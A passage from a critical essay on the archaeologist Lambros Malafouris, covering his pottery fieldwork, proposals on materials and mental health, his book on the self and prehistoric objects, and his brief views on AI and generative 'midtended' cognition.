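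Potters often told the team that clay is alive, or that they become one with it. Malafouris and Koukouti say that researchers cannot take such remarks at face value, but they also refuse to treat them as mistakes or figures of speech. They think the remarks come from a trained sensitivity to what the clay can do. Brinck and Reddy (2019), in *Dialogue in the making*, emphasize emotional involvement with clay and see a potter's sense of being in dialogue with it as a sign of that involvement. They also compared material engagement theory with two other accounts of skill and found that the three explained complementary aspects of it. Potters' reports of unity with clay are useful evidence about their experience, but they are consistent with more than one theory.

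### Creative gestures, causes and effects

The team's other main result concerns what they call creative gestures, the movements in which a potter discovers a new form. They distinguish these from the standard grips that potters learn as apprentices. They say that creative gestures are unplanned and cannot be repeated, tend to occur in the transitions between grips, and disturb the potter's habits. Pointing at a line on a pot only communicates, but using a finger to help make the line may be creative.

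Some of this follows from how the team defined its subject. If a creative gesture is by definition an improvised discovery, potters cannot plan or repeat it. The claim about transitions is a real observation, but the researchers were already looking there. They report finding movements between the grips that "better suited our working hypothesis" of how a creative gesture should behave. The evidence would be stronger if people who did not know the hypothesis watched the films, marked the moments when something new appeared, and chose the same transitions.

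The final report to the European Commission describes a further lesson as "one thing we have learned first-hand": nobody can separate cause from effect in this work, just as nobody can make a pot without getting muddy hands. Malafouris had already published that comparison in 2008, ten years before the project began, so he did not learn this lesson from the potters, though they may have strengthened his conviction.

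The claim is also too strong. The hand and the clay form a continuous loop, so it is hard to tell by watching which is responding to the other. Engineers study such loops by disturbing one part and seeing what changes. Researchers could change the speed of the wheel without warning, or give a potter wetter clay than usual, and measure how quickly the hands respond. Neither of the main papers describes such an experiment.

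Malafouris's deeper reason for doubting that the causes can be separated is that he and his colleagues think the boundaries between potter and clay emerge only through their engagement with each other. They also describe their approach as realist, committed to a world that exists independently of minds. These claims are difficult to combine without some qualification, since clay is wet or dry, and coarse or fine, before any potter touches it.

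### Pottery and wellbeing

A third study took place in Britain, where O'Brien interviewed 25 people between March and July 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many of them were learning pottery at home. They ranged from novices to professionals, and each interview lasted one to two hours over Microsoft Teams. In *Handmade Therapy*, O'Brien, Gallagher and Malafouris (2025) use the interviews to ask how pottery affects hedonic wellbeing, meaning pleasure, comfort and the absence of stress. They did not study pottery as a treatment for any illness.

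Many participants enjoyed the feel of clay and the repetition. One compared throwing to swimming lengths, because both let her switch off. Another said her thoughts took on a different quality while she was coiling or rolling out clay. Several liked leaving a mark on something that responded to them.

But pottery also made some people feel worse, which the authors say writers on clay therapy have largely neglected. Luna, a pseudonym, stayed away from the studio on bad days because she couldn't centre a pot when she wasn't centred herself. Novices were often frustrated by their lack of control. More experienced potters had learned to put a failed pot in the reclaim bucket and start again, but skill could bring new pressures. Maisie, who made pots for a living, found the making itself calming but worried about getting handles attached before the clay dried.

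The interviews show that the same material can soothe one person and upset another, and that skill and circumstances matter. They cannot show how much pottery helps, because O'Brien did not measure wellbeing before and after and had no comparison group. Some participants had taken up pottery after a medical diagnosis because they believed it would help them, which may have influenced what they noticed. The authors do not claim that only clay has these effects, and the comparison with swimming suggests that repetition may explain part of the pleasure.

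Participants also said they enjoyed controlling the clay. This fits awkwardly with material engagement theory, in which the form of a pot arises from the interaction between potter and clay. The authors keep the theory but accept that feeling in control was an important part of the enjoyment.

### Does the fieldwork test the theory?

The team built material engagement theory into the research from the start. Their procedure is "grounded on" the theory, and Malafouris and colleagues write that calling the procedure a method "does not imply separation from theory". Malafouris had stated a similar aim in 2018, when he used pottery making to illustrate how the theory could inform empirical research. Using a theory this way is reasonable, because researchers need some way to decide what to look at. But the team did not say in advance what they might see in a workshop that would count against the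 theory.

O'Brien and her co-authors say in a footnote that their paper does not attempt to justify the theory, and that readers could take it as "one proof of concept" to the extent that the theory describes coherently how and why working with clay helps people. The project's final report on CORDIS makes a much bolder claim, crediting the project with "demonstrating that thinking emerges through making" and with an "empirically supported model" of cognition. The published fieldwork supports the more modest statement. It shows that researchers can use the theory to describe pottery making in detail and to ask potters better questions, but not that the theory explains potters' thinking better than a rival that locates thinking in the brain and gives the hands and clay a large causal role.

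Malafouris and Koukouti have written a longer account of the fieldwork, *Understanding Creative Gesture in Pottery Making*, which Hertford College calls the project's principal deliverable. In August 2026 the college still listed it as in press with Bloomsbury. CORDIS does not include it among the grant's 25 listed publications, though it does include Malafouris's other 2026 book. The longer account could include the comparison between regions and techniques that the shorter papers leave out.

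### Mental health

The grant also helped to pay for a workshop at Oxford in April 2019, where archaeologists met psychiatrists, neuroscientists, designers and museum staff to discuss how materials affect mental health. Malafouris (2019) set out his own proposals in *Understanding the effects of materiality on mental health*, an editorial for the psychiatry journal *BJPsych Bulletin*.

His main example is a person with dementia who moves from home into care. Doctors usually attribute the loss of memory and identity to brain damage. Malafouris does not deny the damage, but he suggests that being separated from familiar rooms and belongings makes the loss worse. He asks which objects people take with them, how they use them afterwards, and whether staff could give better advice on what to bring. He also suggests that most forms of dementia damage the ability to think about absent things more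 than the ability to think with things in the hand. If so, a person who can no longer tell a story about the past might still express something of it by handling a familiar object.

The editorial contains no new data from patients. Malafouris cites earlier studies in which memory books, photograph albums and memory boxes helped people with dementia converse, but he notes that nobody knows exactly how they work. He calls for a long-term study following people with dementia at home and in residential care.

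Frank Röhricht, a psychiatrist with the East London NHS Foundation Trust, attended the 2019 workshop. In *Re-thinging Embodied and Enactive Psychiatry* (2024), he and Malafouris extend the approach to schizophrenia. They chose schizophrenia and dementia because both severely disturb a person's sense of self, although there is little evidence that the two conditions share a brain mechanism. For dementia they concentrate on memory and the continuity of a life story, and for schizophrenia on the feeling of inhabiting one's own body and the experience of time. They propose that guided work with chosen materials and personal objects could strengthen patients' sense of agency and help them connect the present moment with their past.

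This is again a proposal, not a clinical trial. They also write that most cases of the two disorders have no effective treatment, which understates the benefit of antipsychotic drugs. These drugs relieve hallucinations and delusions in many people with schizophrenia, so researchers would have to show what any new therapy adds to them.

Malafouris and Röhricht then wrote "Steps to an EnvironMental health" (2025) with the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese. The paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*.

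Clinicians could test the practical suggestions without settling whether people's belongings are parts of their minds or only good reminders. They could compare care-home residents who get regular help using their own belongings with residents who get the same amount of company without using their belongings. If the first group remembered or communicated more, the belongings would be worth using.

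## Hertford College, People Are STRANGE and his views on AI, 2020 to 2026

Malafouris moved from Keble to a fellowship at Hertford College in 2020, midway through the HANDMADE project. According to Hertford, he also took up his present post at the Institute of Archaeology that year. The University of Oxford's *Recognition of Distinction Awards 2021* lists his title of Professor of Cognitive and Anthropological Archaeology. The award depends partly on how much a scholar's research has influenced the field.

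In 2022 he held visiting posts at La Sapienza's department of architecture and design in Rome and at the University of Palermo. In 2024 he was a senior visiting fellow at the University of Bologna's Umberto Eco centre. He used these visits to work on *People Are STRANGE*, which MIT Press published open access in February 2026. In Rome in April 2022 he finished its chapter on digital technology, and in Bologna in September 2024 he made his final revisions. The John Templeton Foundation's *How making makes us who we are* reports that he wrote the book partly on a grant from the foundation, and gives the book's earlier title as *SelfBound: The Making of Human Consciousness*.

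Malafouris and Koukouti had already written about the subject in *An Anthropological Guide to the Art and Philosophy of Mirror Gazing* (2020), which treats the mirror as a technology that people use to identify themselves. It combines ethnography and philosophy with clinical and experimental cases. One example comes from the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter, who reported that the Biami of Papua New Guinea covered their mouths and hid their heads when they saw their reflections. In a 2024 article that summarises the new book, Malafouris asks whether people 75,000 years ago would have reacted the same way.

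### The self as a process

Malafouris uses "self-consciousness" to mean awareness of experiencing something and of being the one who experiences it. Someone who stubs a toe feels pain, and can also think about being a person in pain. The philosopher Edmund Husserl considered it a paradox that a human being is both a subject who experiences the world and an object within it. Malafouris calls these two sides the "I" and the "me", and wants to know how humans came to have a "me".

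The book's title contains his answer, since STRANGE stands for Situated TRANsactional GEnesis. "Situated" means people and their surroundings form each other. Malafouris borrows an example from the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin, who pointed out that the bark of a tree is part of a woodpecker's environment but the stones at the base of the tree are not. "Transactional" comes from John Dewey and Arthur Bentley. In a transaction, both sides become what they are by dealing with each other, as a person becomes a potter by working clay, whereas two billiard balls that collide remain the same balls. "Genesis" means the process never finishes. Malafouris compares humanity to a vase that is still soft, and thinks most accounts of human evolution treat it as already fired.

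The acronym is also a reply to the psychologist Joseph Henrich, who complained that researchers draw most of their conclusions about human psychology from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Malafouris writes, "If some people are WEIRD all people are STRANGE."

Malafouris calls the continuing process that gathers bodily action and things into a self "self-bounding". In an interview that Hertford College published in 2026, he says that the self "is not something we have; it is something we do". As a potter practises, the feel of clay and the techniques of the workshop become part of what the potter can do, and so of who the potter is. The process can also run in reverse, since Malafouris thinks skilled makers often lose the sense of where they end and the clay begins.

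Malafouris gives two main reasons for denying that the self is inside the brain. He accepts that some brain regions, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, play a special part in self-awareness, but calls it a category mistake to conclude that the self resides there. He also thinks, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, that the feeling of having an inner self is largely a product of modern Western history. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, for example, described Melanesian persons as "dividuals", made up of their relationships and partly distributed among the things they exchange.

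The warning about brain regions is sound, but it rules out only the crudest alternative, since someone who thinks the self is an activity of the whole brain or the whole organism can accept it too. Strathern's evidence concerns how people conceive of persons, and a conception can be wrong, as when many people believed that thinking took place in the heart. Malafouris is aware of this gap and wants to get from ideas about the self to selves as they are. To do this, he looks in prehistory for cases in which things changed what a self could be.

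### Stone knapping and the sense of agency

Malafouris had argued in 2010 that a knapper's intentions take shape during the knapping. In chapter 10 of the new book, he argues that the knapper's sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who is doing something, took shape there as well. Toolmakers in East Africa were striking sharp flakes from stones by about 2.6 million years ago and perhaps much earlier. Malafouris thinks that early knappers needed no self-awareness to make tools, and acquired some by knapping.

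Unlike ordinary gestures, each blow leaves a scar on the stone, so the core becomes a record of the knapper's past actions. Failed blows interrupt the work and draw attention to what the knapper has just done. With practice the knapper learns to predict how a flake will come off. Malafouris compares the stone to a mirror because it lets knappers notice things about their own bodies that they usually miss.

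He supports this with experiments on intentional binding. Participants watch a clock, make a movement that sets off a tone, and report when they moved and when they heard the tone. They place a voluntary movement later than it happened and the tone earlier, so the two seem closer together. This does not happen with involuntary movements. The effect is also larger when participants believe they set off the tone than when they believe somebody else did. Researchers therefore use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. Malafouris proposes that a knapper's mind drew the blow and the flake together in the same way, and that this helped produce a feeling of being the cause.

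The experiments fit this proposal poorly. Malafouris calls a belief about what caused the tone an "essential precondition" of binding. If he is right, knappers must already have believed that their blows caused the flakes, and binding could have strengthened that belief but not created it. The timing is also a problem, because experimenters usually leave a short delay between the movement and the tone, whereas a flake comes off almost as the hammer lands. Malafouris gets an interval only by counting from the beginning of the blow.

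Binding also seems too common to explain what he wants it to, since pressing a key is enough to produce it. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, choose a hammer to suit the hardness of the nut, and in some cases adjust the force of the blow. Malafouris still thinks they lack a proper sense of agency, because they do not understand how causes work. He therefore needs a feature of knapping that nut-cracking lacks. The lasting scar on the core is a better candidate than binding, and his argument might be stronger if he relied on the scar alone.

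He also describes agency in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the chapter on potters he calls the awareness of agency "largely an illusion", but in the chapter on knappers he says that early humans "discovered" their power to cause things. He may mean that people do cause things and are mistaken only in feeling that they act alone.

Archaeologists can infer from stone tools how well their makers controlled a blow, which rocks they preferred and how their skills changed, but not what knapping felt like. Modern knappers can describe the feeling, but Malafouris warns against projecting their reports onto the past, because these knappers have language and already know what it is like to be an agent. Researchers could still test part of his idea by measuring intentional binding in beginners before and after several months of knapping, and comparing them with people learning a skill that leaves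 no lasting trace. A larger change in the knappers would make his mechanism more plausible, but it would not show when early humans first acquired a sense of agency.

### The Blombos beads and the mirror test

Malafouris's other prehistoric argument concerns the step from feeling oneself act to seeing oneself as others do. His evidence is the pierced shells from Blombos Cave. Archaeologists have examined the holes under microscopes and compared them with holes they made themselves, and there is little doubt that people collected, pierced and wore the shells. Many archaeologists also interpret the beads as symbols, and therefore as a sign that their wearers had language. Malafouris thinks an ornament need not be a symbol, and asks how wearing one affects a person.

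He compares the beads with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a sticker on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. Children who reach for their own forehead have recognised themselves, and many psychologists take this as a sign that they have a concept of self. Malafouris thinks the bead marks a similar stage in prehistory and helped bring it about. A bead is attached to the wearer's body but faces other people. It makes wearers attend to how they look from outside, and so turns the "I" into a "me". He compares it to a reflexive pronoun that people could use before they had the words.

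The comparison is flawed because the mirror test depends on the child not knowing about the sticker until it appears in the mirror. People who put on beads know they are wearing them and presumably expect others to see them. Malafouris writes that the decorated body "must be aware" that others can see it, which suggests that the awareness came before the bead. He could avoid this circularity with a more gradual account, in which people hung shells on one another for some other reason and learned from the reactions. But then the awareness would come mostly from other people's attention, and people also look at faces without ornaments.

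He also weakens the comparison in his opening chapter, where he says that chimpanzees and dolphins may pass the mirror test, but that passing does not imply self-consciousness in the full human sense. By that reasoning, a bead equivalent to passing the test would not imply it either.

Malafouris does not claim that only beads could have produced this change. That is sensible, because feathers and body paint rarely survive, but it makes his argument hard to refute. If archaeologists found a self-aware population without beads, he could suppose that some other practice had the same effect. Malafouris notes that pronouns like "me" and "I" do not fossilise. The beads are good evidence that some people at Blombos cared how they looked to others by about 75,000 years ago, but they don't show how much older that kind of self-awareness was or what caused it.

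### Digital things and self-tracking

Chapter 11 extends the argument from shells to smartphones. Malafouris and Kåre Poulsgaard had already published papers in 2017 and 2023 about architects who design on computers. They used the term "digital materiality" for how layers of mathematics, code and software shape what an architect can see and try out. In their view, a digital model is as real a part of designing as a physical one.

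In the book Malafouris extends this to digital things in general. He discusses a calculator app, whose buttons are made of light and vanish when the user closes it. He counts the app as material because it makes a difference to what people do. Unlike a wooden counting device, the app can't touch people or be touched by them, since they touch only the screen.

This is a very broad use of the word "material". Prime numbers also affect what people do, but few would call them material. He could make the same point without redefining the word, since software depends on physical devices and changes how people act. The observation about touch is more useful because so much of his theory depends on how clay and stone resist the hand.

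It also explains why he worries about self-tracking, the use of phones and wearable sensors to record steps, sleep, pulse or calories. A commercial algorithm selects what to record and turns it into numbers, and people may come to trust the numbers more than their own experience. He calls such data "phenomenologically thin", meaning that it contains little of what living through the day was like, such as whether a walk was enjoyable. He told the John Templeton Foundation that people often take this data, and their own online profiles, "for more than it really is". He doesn't object to people measuring themselves. Parents have long marked their children's heights on a wall, and he describes the scars on a knapper's core as a prehistoric form of self-tracking.

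Malafouris makes a similar complaint about social media, where people adjust their behaviour to attract more "likes" and algorithms then show them more of what they already liked. He also thinks that people are less attached to digital possessions than to physical ones, and that a phone becomes obsolete before its owner can grow attached to it. He advises people to use digital technology deliberately and to balance it by continuing to work with physical materials.

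For these claims he relies mainly on sociologists and other theorists, and has no fieldwork comparable to his years with potters. Some of the claims are doubtful as generalisations. Someone who loses a phone containing ten years of family photographs may grieve as much as someone who loses an album. Researchers could check this by asking people which objects and files they would most hate to lose, and why.

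### His remarks on AI

Malafouris finished writing the digital chapter seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even after his final revisions, the chapter does not discuss chatbots or programs that generate text and images. His remarks on AI are brief, and most apply to digital technology as a whole.

Malafouris's sharpest criticism of AI is about skill. He writes that "market-driven de-skilled AI" is quickly replacing the skilled collaboration of people and machines. He thinks societies used to help develop their tools, whereas companies now give them finished products and expect them to adopt them. A potter can alter a technique while using it, but most users of a commercial AI system have no say in how it works. Malafouris wants people to be able to negotiate over new technologies before they are obliged to use them.

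In the epilogue, however, he writes that nothing in the present phase of computing and AI is "inherently more advanced, complex, or threatening" than earlier technological transformations. In his view, technology has always changed people, and the difference now is that they are more aware of it. Yet in chapter 11 he acknowledges that many recent changes are happening at an unprecedented pace. The two statements are compatible if "inherently" refers to the technology itself and not to the pace of change. But a fast pace can itself be a threat, because it leaves people less time to learn what a tool does to them, and by his own account that learning is what protects them.

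Malafouris is sceptical about machine consciousness but does not rule it out. He thinks that algorithms describe human consciousness very poorly, because it depends on a living body in a particular situation, but that they "may well provide the basis for a future kind of artificial consciousness". He does not explain what such a consciousness would be like or how anyone would recognise it.

A talk he gave at the University of Sussex in June 2024 helps to explain the scepticism. The abstract, published online by XSCAPE (2024), the project behind the workshop, uses "AI" throughout to mean active inference, a theory in which people perceive and act so as to reduce the errors in their predictions. Malafouris argued that a mathematical model of a potter leaves out most of what matters about the clay, and that potters often welcome surprises, whereas the theory holds that they minimise error. He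 also rejected the idea that thinking is like software and could run on any suitable hardware, because the materials would then make no difference. Wheeler had pointed out the same conflict in 2010. If Malafouris is right, nobody could move a human mind onto a computer unchanged, though a computer might still have a mind of another sort. In July 2024 he took part in a conference on "Life, Mind, and the Challenge of AI" at MedILS, a life sciences institute in Croatia, with philosophers including Shaun Gallagher and Alva Noë.

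In the 2026 interview with Hertford College, he says that people discuss at length what AI does for them or knows about them, but neglect the question of "what kinds of selves" it makes possible. He does not discuss alignment (whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend), catastrophic risk or AI regulation in the interview, the digital chapter or the epilogue.

### Clay that shapes itself

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), philosophers at the University of the Basque Country, give a reason to doubt that AI continues the history of tools in the way Malafouris describes. Their paper, *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from his example of the potter and the clay, in which only the potter has purposes. With generative AI, they write, it is as if the clay were "starting to shape itself by anticipating our movements", drawing on the whole history of pottery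 and on the potter's earlier work.

They illustrate this with a speaker who is looking for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it, but the opinion is still the speaker's. When an AI system supplies such pieces while a person is writing or drawing, and the person adopts them and still feels like the author, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the process "midtended", between intended and extended. They think generative AI differs from a notebook, which only keeps what its owner put there, and from a colleague, who has purposes and can be argued with. In their view, it has no purposes of its own, but its output has the structure of purposeful work because it learned from things that people made on purpose.

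Midtended thinking covers only part of what people do with AI. When someone asks for a complete picture and receives it, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this a conversation, because the two sides exchange finished pieces. Having an AI agent complete a long task alone is even further from midtended thinking, and closer to the loss of skill that worries Malafouris. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also suggested in 2024 that generative AI might be reaching a plateau, which would have kept midtended thinking rare. AI has progressed since then, so that reason for expecting it to stay rare no longer holds.

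Malafouris could reply that clay has always contributed to the pot, and that a more active material is still a material. But clay yields or cracks under the hand without predicting what the potter wants, whereas AI can predict what its user wants. Malafouris has long insisted that the particular properties of a material matter, so he has good reason to care about this difference.

This difference need not make AI more threatening, but another of their examples suggests how it could. A diner wearing AI glasses hesitates over the wine, and a voice in the diner's ear suggests a brand that has paid for the recommendation. The diner orders it and may never know whether the choice was really their own. Advertisers have always tried to influence what people want, but they could not pay to steer a potter's thinking through the clay. Malafouris already distrusts technology that the market imposes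 on people, and this example gives him a reason to reconsider his claim that AI is no more threatening than earlier tools.
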